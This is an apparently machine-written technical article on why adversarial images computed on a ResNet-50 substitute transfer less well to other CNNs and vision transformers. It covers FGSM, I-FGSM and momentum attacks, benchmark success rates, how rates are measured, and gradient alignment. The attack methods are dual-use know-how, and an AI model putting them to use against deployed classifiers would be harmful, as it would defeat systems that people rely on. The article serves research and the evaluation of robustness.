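# Transfer of adversarial examples from a substitute convolutional network to other convolutional networks and transformers, and why success drops

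## Image classifiers and how adversarial examples are computed

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person still recognises the object in it, but an image classifier labels it wrongly. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute such an image directly. Without them, the attacker can compute the image on a different network, the substitute, and submit it to the classifier they want to fool, the victim. If the victim also mislabels the image, the adversarial example transfers. The altered image nearly always fools the substitute, but it fools other networks of the same general type less often and seldom fools a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier, unless the attacker has taken special measures.

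### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many transfer experiments, has 1,000 labels in its standard version and about 1.3 million training images. The classifier receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels as a list of 150,528 brightness values. The network computes one score per label from these values, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the label with the highest probability.

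The loss is a single number for how wrong that output is. Most work uses the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and rises to about 2.30 when that probability is 0.1.

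To train a network, a developer computes how the loss on a fixed set of images changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each of the image's 150,528 brightness values. These slopes form the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ(x, y). A positive entry means that slightly increasing that brightness value raises the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

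### One image in two architectures

Any network of this kind has a gradient with respect to the input pixels, but which pixels have large gradients depends on how the network processes the image.

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the brightness values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a map of where one small pattern occurs. ResNet-50 is a typical CNN. It is one of the residual networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In these networks, each block of layers computes only a correction, which a skip connection adds to the block's input. This made networks of up to 152 layers practical to train. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification*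 (2025), a medical application of ResNet-50, gives the sizes of its filters and maps. The network first applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a 224 by 224 image. Four stages of blocks with filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 follow, and the maps shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 while the number of filters grows.

A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. In an example from *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), the first layer has 5 by 5 filters, so each of its units depends on 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. Units in the second layer combine neighbouring first-layer units and so depend on a somewhat larger area, and the fields keep growing with depth. However, according to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence within a receptive field tends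 towards a bell curve, so only a fraction of its pixels have a real effect.

A vision transformer, or ViT, begins by cutting the image up. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer over from language processing with as few changes as they could. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image gives (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 brightness values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. The network adds a learned code for the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the classification token, in front of the sequence. Then come layers of attention, 12 of them in the Base model. In each layer every patch vector produces a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

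attention(q, k, v) = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) · v

where d is the length of a query vector. In words: the layer compares one patch's query with the keys of all patches, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and passes on the average of all the values under those weights. Several of these operations, called heads, run side by side. The final state of the classification token determines the label.

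In a vision transformer (ViT), a patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, which a 7 by 7 convolutional filter cannot do. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a CNN has locality built in, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. In the lowest layers of trained ViTs, they found that some heads attended to most of the image while others attended mainly to nearby patches. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that receptive fields grow gradually in ResNets, whereas in ViTs they are larger from the low layers on and become much more global midway through the network. Architecture may also affect which cues a network uses. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that local connections can push a CNN towards classifying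 by texture rather than shape.

A ViT victim may differ from a ResNet substitute in training data as well as architecture, which complicates the comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and matched or surpassed them only after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. The lower layers of a ViT trained only on ImageNet also fail to learn local attention, according to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*

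Many of the victim models in transfer experiments fall between CNNs and transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes ConvNeXt as a CNN with features borrowed from transformers, including larger filters that imitate global attention and an input cut into patches. Visformer uses convolutions in its early stages and attention later. Swin uses attention throughout but confines it to small windows, which shift between layers so that information can pass from one window to another. PiT is closer to the plain ViT but adds pooling steps that shrink the grid of patches with depth, much as a CNN shrinks its feature maps. MLP-Mixer is a separate design. It cuts the image into patches like a ViT, but it has neither attention nor sliding filters, and mixes information between patches through ordinary layers with fixed learned weights.

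### The attack as a maximisation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Most later work turns the problem round: it fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than one hundred transfer attacks, state it as

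maximise J(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. It is usually measured in the maximum norm (‖·‖∞), which limits how much each brightness value can change but not how many values change. Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16/255, so a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 84 to 116. Kurakin and colleagues also went no higher than 16, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

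This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and minimises the loss for that label. Neither attack is guaranteed to succeed, since the loss on the true label can rise without changing the predicted label.

The simplest method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They treat the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near x. On a straight line, the best use of the budget is to move every brightness value by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

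x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and a classifier that computes the score z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and gives the label "cat" the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with "dog" as the only alternative. The score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, the probability of "cat" is 0.62, and the classifier correctly outputs "cat" with a loss of 0.47. For this classifier the slope of the loss at each pixel is −(1 − 0.62) times the pixel's weight. With a budget of 0.1, one FGSM step looks like this:

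| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Slope of the loss | Sign | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.76 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3 | +1.13 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.38 | −1 | 0.4 |

The new score is 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.475, the loss rises to 0.74, and the output flips to "dog". Brightening all three pixels by 0.1 would have used the same budget and left the score at 0.5, so the flip comes from the direction of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, meaning that no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

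With only three pixels, the limit on the change to each pixel had to be fairly large. Real images need a much smaller limit, because it applies to each brightness value separately and the effects add up over all of them. If a linear classifier had 150,528 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, changing each input by 1/255 in the right direction would shift its score by about 5.9.

Deep networks are not linear, and a slope measured at the original image can be wrong by the end of a full step. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and computed a fresh gradient before each one. Their "basic iterative method" now usually goes by the name I-FGSM:

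xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any value outside the budget or the valid brightness range to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 out of 255 per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. A common alternative divides the budget evenly, with α = ε/T for T steps; Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point near the original image. Clipping is essential in PGD because the starting point already uses part of the budget and the step size can be chosen freely.

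I-FGSM follows whatever the latest gradient dictates, so a pixel whose slope changes sign from step to step just moves back and forth. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory. Their method, MI-FGSM (MIM in some papers), keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

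The total starts at zero. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps back counts for an eighth of its original weight, and with μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries (‖·‖₁) because they saw gradients vary widely in scale between steps, and without the division a few large ones would dominate the total. The momentum is meant to steady the direction and carry the search past poor local maxima, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but well below what the budget allows. They designed MI-FGSM with transfer in mind, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses it as the default starting point for several classes of attack.

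### What the attacker has access to

All these update rules use the gradient ∇ₓJ, and computing it requires the network's weights. A white-box attack computes the gradient on the victim network itself. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's weights but can proceed without them in two ways.

One is to query the victim: send it images, look at the answers, and adjust. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the victim's numerical outputs, from decision-based attacks, which have only the final label to go on. The other is the transfer attack. Here the attacker runs FGSM, MI-FGSM or a more elaborate method on a substitute, with full white-box access to it, and hands the finished image to the victim. The computation needs no contact with the victim at all, which leaves the victim's operator no run of suspicious queries to notice. The price is that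 the gradient belongs to the wrong network. (The two routes can also meet, when an attacker trains the substitute on the victim's answers.)

### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that a gradient from one network could help fool another, because they had expected the exact form of a minimal perturbation to depend on chance details of a single training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small non-convolutional networks on each half. Adversarial examples computed on one network caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the perturbations by about 40% on average, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged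 size still caused under 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be rare points scattered densely among normal images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this makes transfer harder to explain, since two networks would be unlikely to share the same scattered points. They argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that a perturbation works on a second network if it points even roughly along that network's gradient and the budget is large enough. In the three-pixel example, suppose a victim computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃. Like the first classifier, it gives the original image a score of 0.5, but its third weight has the opposite sign. The first classifier's adversarial example lowers the victim's score only to 0.1, which does not change its label. With a budget of 0.15, the same direction lowers the score to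 −0.1, and the victim misclassifies the image too.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data, and that classifier's weights stay much the same whichever sample of the data it is trained on. In their test on MNIST, a deep network and softmax regression (a simple linear-type classifier) gave the same wrong label on 84.6% of the adversarial examples that fooled both. The deep network's agreement with a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, was 54.3%. The gap supports their explanation, although they conceded that it does not account for every error that networks share.

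## How the gap is measured and how large it is

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer as an error rate, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported it as the share of wrong labels on which two networks agree. Most later papers use a success rate, the share of adversarial examples that a model mislabels. This rate is called white-box success for the substitute and black-box success for the victim. The gap is white-box success minus black-box success, in percentage points, for the same attack, images and perturbation budget. For example, if the substitute mislabels 99% of the adversarial examples and the victim mislabels 30%, the gap is 69 points. Papers differ in which images they count, and that choice alone can change the gap substantially.

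### Which images count

Wang and colleagues use the simplest definition in their 2026 benchmark:

raw success rate = (number of adversarial examples x′ with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of all adversarial examples)

Here f(x′) is the label that the tested model outputs and y is the true label. The formula has no condition on the original image, so a photograph that the model mislabels both before and after the attack counts as a success.

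Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, use a stricter rate. For each pair of models they first collect m images that both the substitute and the victim label correctly, and only then attack:

both-correct rate = (number of the m images whose adversarial version the victim mislabels) / m

A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. An attacker has 1,000 photographs. Before the attack, the substitute mislabels 100 and the victim mislabels 200, including 60 that both mislabel, so both models label 760 correctly. After the attack, the substitute mislabels all 1,000. The victim still mislabels its original 200 and 160 more, of which 152 are among the 760 that both models had labeled correctly.

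| Rate | White-box success | Black-box success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 360 / 1,000 = 36% | 64 points |
| Both-correct | 760 / 760 = 100% | 152 / 760 = 20% | 80 points |

The perturbations are identical in both rows. On the raw rate, an attacker who submitted the photographs unaltered would already score 20%.

If the victim's original mistakes all survive the attack, the raw rate splits into two parts:

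raw rate = e + (1 − e) · s

where e is the victim's error rate on clean images and s is the share of its correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. In the example, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Turned round, s = (raw rate − e) / (1 − e), which gives a rough correction wherever the clean error is known. The assumption is not exact, because a perturbation will now and then push a mislabelled image back to its true label.

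Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, use a different denominator. Their "fooling rate" is the share of adversarial examples successful on the substitute that also fool the victim. This changes the result little when white-box success is close to 100%, but a lot when the attack is weak. Suppose both models label 1,000 images correctly, and the attack fools the substitute on 500 of them and the victim on 100, with 90 images in common. Over all images, white-box success is 50% and black-box success is 10%, so the gap is 40 points. The fooling rate is 90 / 500 = 18%. Because it excludes images that failed to fool the substitute, white-box success is 100% by construction and the gap becomes 82 points.

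### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compute their adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and test them on twelve other models. They use 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible dataset, shrunk from 299 by 299 to 224 by 224 pixels. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and the untargeted attacks take ten steps. Three of the twelve models are ordinary CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and four use attention (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences. AT is an adversarially trained classifier, HGD removes noise from the image before classification, and RS (randomised smoothing) classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation from the image, DiffPure with a diffusion model.

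I-FGSM, the plain iterative attack, gives this row:

| Model tested | Type | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | the substitute | 99.6% | – |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 36.5% | 63.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | CNN | 33.6% | 66.0 |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 17.7% | 81.9 |
| Swin | attention in windows | 15.7% | 83.9 |
| Visformer | convolution, then attention | 14.4% | 85.2 |
| PiT | transformer with pooling | 11.7% | 87.9 |
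| ViT | plain transformer | 7.5% | 92.1 |
| NRP | defence | 42.3% | 57.3 |
| AT | defence | 39.7% | 59.9 |
| RS | defence | 26.2% | 73.4 |
| DiffPure | defence | 8.7% | 90.9 |
| HGD | defence | 5.9% | 93.7 |

The attack success rate averages 29.3% over the three other CNNs and 12.3% over the four attention-based designs. Most of the drop therefore occurs between ResNet-50 and the other CNNs, where the rate falls by about 70 points. It falls another 17 points from those CNNs to the transformers, which is still a large relative drop, since it removes more than half of the success that remained.

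The two groups are also less sharply divided than their averages suggest. Inception-v3, a CNN, is only 2.0 points easier to fool than Swin. With 1,000 images, a rate near 17% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points, so the order of those two could easily change with a different set of photographs. The 29-point gap between VGG-16 and ViT is far outside that margin.

I-FGSM has the lowest average success of the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, so its row shows how well an attack transfers without being designed for it. Attacks built for transfer succeed far more often when generated on the same ResNet-50, and the strongest reaches 90.6% success on the same ViT.

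Wang and colleagues also report an average success rate for each attack, which is 27.7% for I-FGSM. This average includes the 99.6% on the substitute. Over the twelve victims alone, it is 21.7%.

### An adversarially trained victim that seems easy to fool

The 39.7% for adversarial training (AT) looks wrong. AT trains a model on adversarial examples so that it will resist them, yet I-FGSM appears to fool the AT model more often than it fools the undefended VGG-16.

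The victim's mistakes on clean images may explain the 39.7%. Wang and colleagues took the model from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which describes ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Such classifiers tend to lose accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports 60.2% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, an error of 39.8%, for a comparable ResNet-50 trained by a related method against a budget of 4/255. If the benchmark's victim has a similar clean error, the attack achieved almost nothing, and the 39.7% is just e in the formula above.

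A row for unaltered images would have settled the question, but the benchmark's table of gradient attacks doesn't include one. Two other patterns in the results can be used instead.

If clean errors make up nearly all of a model's measured success rate, a better attack should barely change that rate. On VGG-16, the success rate was 54.6% for FGSM, 36.5% for I-FGSM and 57.9% for MI-FGSM, a spread of 21 points. On AT, the same attacks scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%, a spread of less than one point. The rates on RS were also close, at 26.8%, 26.2% and 27.4%, so much of the RS rate is probably clean error too.

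Targeted attacks measure transfer more precisely, because a victim model's ordinary mistakes rarely match the wrong label the attacker chose. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against AT, including one that succeeded on 80.5% against VGG-16.

The near-perfect match between 39.8% and 39.7% is weak evidence on its own because the figures come from different models and different images. The benchmark's images also appear to be easier than ImageNet as a whole. Mahmood and colleagues measured a clean error of 19.7% for their ViT-B-16 on ImageNet, whereas the benchmark's ViT misclassified only 7.5% of its images even after an attack. Either the benchmark's ViT is far more accurate or the 1,000 photographs are easier than average, in which case AT would also make fewer mistakes on them. The main evidence for clean error is the flat response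 to different attacks and the failure of the targeted ones.

Transferred examples do much less damage to AT, the "free" ResNet-50, than an attack with full access to the network. In its developers' tests, PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 4/255 lowered its accuracy from 60.2% to 31.9%, a drop of about 28 points. With the benchmark's budget of 16/255, which is four times as large, I-FGSM examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 add hardly any errors.

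The 59.9-point gap for the adversarially trained model (AT) is therefore too small. If its clean error is about 39%, the attack turned only about 1% of its correct answers into wrong ones, and the corrected gap is close to 99 points. It ranks among the weakest of the thirteen victims by the raw figures, though it is probably the hardest to fool.

### Different weights, then a different family

A ViT victim differs from the convolutional substitute in its weights, its architecture and probably its training. Measuring the effect of different weights alone requires a victim with the same architecture and training data as the substitute, but trained separately.

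Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between CNNs and ViTs in 2021, when they knew of no large study of it. They used ImageNet and two collections of very small photographs, CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On the CIFAR collections they tested eight models: four ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models, or BiTs. A BiT is also a CNN, but like a ViT, it is pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than standard ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on the smaller one. For every pair of models, they gathered 1,000 images that both labelled correctly. The budget was 0.031 on the CIFAR collections, which is about 8/255, and 0.062 on ImageNet, about 16/255. PGD took 20 steps, according to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*.

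To fill the places in the table where substitute and victim are the same model, they trained an independent copy and attacked that. With ResNet-56 as the substitute, the results were:

| Victim | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute itself (white-box, PGD) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Independent copy of ResNet-56 | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-164 | 87.2% | 68.9% |
| BiT-50x1 | 22.5% | 31.4% |
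| BiT-101x3 | 11.8% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT hybrid | 9.7% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 9.0% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B-32 | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 5.3% | 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between ResNet-56 and ViT-L-16 is 94.7 points. Changing only the victim's weights accounts for 14.1 of these points, and changing its model family and training as well accounts for the other 80.6. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 29.0 and 55.5 points. Chance differences between training runs therefore account for 15% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and a third of it on CIFAR-100.

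Although ResNet-164 is almost three times as deep as ResNet-56, the examples fooled it about as often as they fooled the copy, and the small differences in either direction are within sampling error.

The change from convolution to attention cannot explain every drop in success, which makes it hard to attribute the 80.6-point gap to attention. BiT-50x1 is convolutional throughout, yet success on it is 63.4 points below the 85.9% on the ResNet-56 copy. On CIFAR-100, BiT-101x3 was as hard to fool as ViT-B-16 and the hybrid. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-56 can evidently transfer about as poorly to a convolutional network as to a transformer if the network's training is different enough. The BiTs also differ from ResNet-56 in size and accuracy (97.5% and 98.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 92.8%), so these results do not show that pre-training alone is responsible.

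Some copies may be more independent of each other than others. On CIFAR-10, examples from one BiT copy fooled the other 100% of the time, and for the ViTs without convolutional parts the rate was between 89.6% and 99.6%. The ResNet copies were less alike, with a rate of about 86%. One possible reason is that two copies of a pre-trained model started fine-tuning from the same weights and so shared much of their training. Mahmood and colleagues trained no copies for ImageNet because of the cost, so the split cannot be repeated there.

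Each entry in the table by Mahmood and colleagues is the highest of three results, from FGSM, PGD and MIM (the momentum attack MI-FGSM). This pushes the figures up slightly and means that neighbouring entries may come from different attacks, both of which affect how far one can trust the split. In a separate experiment, they found that MIM examples transferred better than those from the other two attacks, so most entries probably come from MIM.

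The other problem is that the rows of the table are the substitutes according to the caption, but the columns are according to the body text. A worked example in the text shows that the caption is right, because it gives 5.7% for examples from BiT-50x1 tested on ViT-L-16, and that number is in the BiT-50x1 row. If the columns were the substitutes, the figure for ResNet-56 against ViT-L-16 would be 13.0% instead of 5.3%, and the drop from the copy's 85.9% would be 72.9 points instead of 80.6.

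### The same pair, three different answers

Three studies have attacked a ViT from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-type photographs with a budget of about 16/255. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and ran PGD for 40 steps of 2/255. Their results and those of the two other studies are far apart:

| Study | Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 100.0% | 40.9% | 2.3% |
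| Yu and colleagues | MI-FGSM | 99.98% | 62.0% | 6.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | best of three | 100.0% | not tested | 23.8% |

On VGG-16, Yu's and Wang's groups nearly agree. On the ViT, the highest figure in the table is ten times the lowest.

Image selection accounts for some of this difference. Yu and colleagues kept only images that all seven of their substitutes labelled correctly, and one of the seven is the ViT-B/16 in the table. Their 2.3% therefore includes no clean errors, whereas Wang's 7.5% may. If the benchmark's ViT mislabels 5.3% of the clean images, the formula from the start of this section turns a true effect of 2.3% into a raw rate of 7.5%, matching Wang's figure. But the same clean error would raise Yu's 6.2% for MI-FGSM only to about 11%, and Wang's group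 found 14.5%, so something else must also differ between the studies. Requiring seven models to be right may also select easy photographs, which lie further from any wrong label and are harder to attack.

Selecting images that seven models classify correctly rules out ordinary errors only for those models. The victims in Yu's study include three sizes of DeiT, a ViT with a more efficient training method. PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled the base size 2.4% of the time and the tiny size 8.2%. The base size was one of the seven models used to select the images and the tiny size was not, so part of the difference may come from images that the tiny model mislabels even without an attack.

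**Differences in pre-trained weights** also affect the results. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of pre-trained models, has updated its ResNets with stronger data augmentation, which made them more robust. They recommend the new weights, but two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may therefore use different networks. The white-box results for FGSM suggest that this has happened. Mahmood and colleagues fooled their ResNet-50 on 88.2% of images in a single step. Wang and colleagues managed 49.2% with almost the same budget, and their rate would include any images the network misclassified without an attack. Different weights are the most likely cause, since FGSM always takes one step and a white-box attack has no separate victim. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the substitute used to compute the attack, so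 the gap was −5.4 points.

**The budget** is nearly the same in all three studies, but changing it has a strong effect. Yu and colleagues found that most attacks transfer better as the budget grows, and that the ranking of the attacks changes with it. However, IR, an attack that penalises interaction between parts of the perturbation, transferred better to CNNs at 16/255 than at 32/255. White-box success reaches its ceiling at a much smaller budget. *Adversarial Training for Free!* reports that PGD with 50 steps and a budget of only 2/255 leaves an ordinary ImageNet classifier with about 0.05% accuracy. Increasing the budget further can hardly raise white-box success and only helps the attack transfer to other models. A larger budget therefore narrows the gap even if the substitute and victim are no more alike, so gaps from papers that use different budgets are not comparable.

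A limit on the maximum norm does not determine how much of the budget an attack uses. Yu and colleagues measured the length of the perturbations (the square root of the summed squared changes) and found little relation between length and transfer. Perturbations computed on Inception-v3 were the longest, yet under most attacks Inception-v3 was among the least useful substitutes.

**Saving the image** changes it, because an attack program can hold a brightness of 103.2 but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues criticise studies that test the unrounded version, since in practice attackers submit files, and they recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before measuring success. After ten steps of 1.6, a brightness value that started as a whole number is 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 away from it, unless it has hit the end of the brightness range. Rounding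 then moves it by at most 0.4, and PNG stores the result exactly. JPG discards fine detail to save space and can remove part of the perturbation, so the two formats are not interchangeable in an experiment. Rounding can also make a change exceed the budget. Mahmood and colleagues used a limit of 0.031 for the CIFAR collections, which corresponds to 7.9 brightness levels, and a change of 7.9 becomes 8 in a file.

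The three studies differ in several of these respects at once, so we cannot tell from their figures how much each difference contributes. Gaps reported in the same paper can be compared with some confidence, but when the gaps come from different papers, only large differences between them mean much.

### Which victims and attacks papers compare

For years, most papers that proposed a new transfer attack tested it on a handful of CNNs. Yu and colleagues argue that this made transfer look easier than it is, because all CNNs share some architectural biases. Their 18 victim networks include seven transformers and two less common kinds of network, spiking and dynamic. Spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses once their input passes a threshold, were easy to fool. PGD examples from ResNet-50 succeeded against them between 35.3% and 53.8% of the time, possibly in part because the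 spiking networks in the study were converted CNNs. Success rates were only 7.3% to 10.1% against dynamic networks, which first process a shrunken version of the image and then selected patches of it, although these networks also consist of convolutional blocks.

With this wider set, the ranking of attacks depended on the victim. LinBP and SGM, both adapted to ResNet-50, change how the gradient travels back through the network. LinBP skips the non-linear layers on the way back, while SGM gives more weight to the skip connections. On VGG-16, LinBP had the higher success rate, at 91.5% against 85.4% for SGM. On ViT-B/16 the order was reversed, with 9.5% for LinBP and 13.4% for SGM, so a test on CNNs alone would have favored the attack that does worse on transformers.

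Yu and colleagues propose three stricter scores. They give PGD examples from ResNet-50 the following results:

- When the 18 models vote as one, by averaging their output probabilities, the examples fool the combined classifier 2.68% of the time.
- An example fools 4.22 of the 18 models on average. The 18 include ResNet-50 itself, which it nearly always fools, so it fools only about three of the other 17.
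- Only 0.10% of the examples, or five images in 5,000, fool all 18 models.

The last score depends heavily on the list of models. Adding a victim can only lower it, and one very robust model would bring it close to zero however well the examples transferred to the rest. The score also conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models. A few do by the paper's own count, and the share rises to 5.56% with a ViT as the substitute and a better attack. One unusual victim has less effect on the averaged classifier's result, but that result doesn't show which models resisted.

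Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under identical conditions and found that several newer methods did worse than older ones, which the newer methods' papers had presumably left out of their comparisons. For example, AI-FGTM averaged 36.3% over all thirteen models, while the earlier VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. Some papers had compared attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient with attacks that only refine the update rule, although the two can be combined and the first kind usually does better. Many recent attacks also average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, so "ten steps" may mean ten gradient computations in one paper and many times that in another. Wang and colleagues ask that papers report how much computation their attacks use.

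*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) also finds that the field lacks systematic evaluation, and tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares pairs of models within the same family on medical images. In the white-box setting, the iterative attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time. Average success between ViTs was almost as high, ranging from 91.1% to 93.4% across pairs. Between CNNs, it varied with the pair and with which model was the substitute, and ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool. The high figures for ViTs do not carry over to ordinary photographs. In Yu's study, PGD examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16, a larger model of the same design, only 36.4% of the time.

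## How far the gradients of substitute and victim agree

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation transfers if it is large enough and points even roughly along the victim's gradient. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a formula that predicts the rise in the victim's loss from the length of the victim's gradient and its angle to the substitute's gradient.

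### The first-order formula

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss at the original image x, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is close to a straight line:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · g

The product δ · g multiplies each pixel's change by the victim's slope at that pixel and adds up the results. Demontis and colleagues work mainly with an L2 budget, which limits the length of the whole perturbation to ε. On a straight-line loss, the best perturbation of that length points exactly along the gradient. An attacker with full access to the victim therefore chooses δ = ε · g / ‖g‖, and the victim's loss rises by

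white-box gain = ε · ‖g‖

An attacker who has only the substitute chooses δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖ instead. Putting this into the same straight line gives

transfer gain = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

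For example, a two-pixel image might have a victim gradient of (3, 4) and a substitute gradient of (1, −0.2). The gradients have lengths 5 and 1.02, and their dot product is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Their alignment, the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore 2.2 / (5 × 1.02) = 0.43.

| Attack | Change to the two pixels | Change in the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, L2 | (0.060, 0.080) | +0.50 |
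| Transfer, L2 | (0.098, −0.020) | +0.22 |
| White-box, sign step | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.70 |
| Transfer, sign step | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 |

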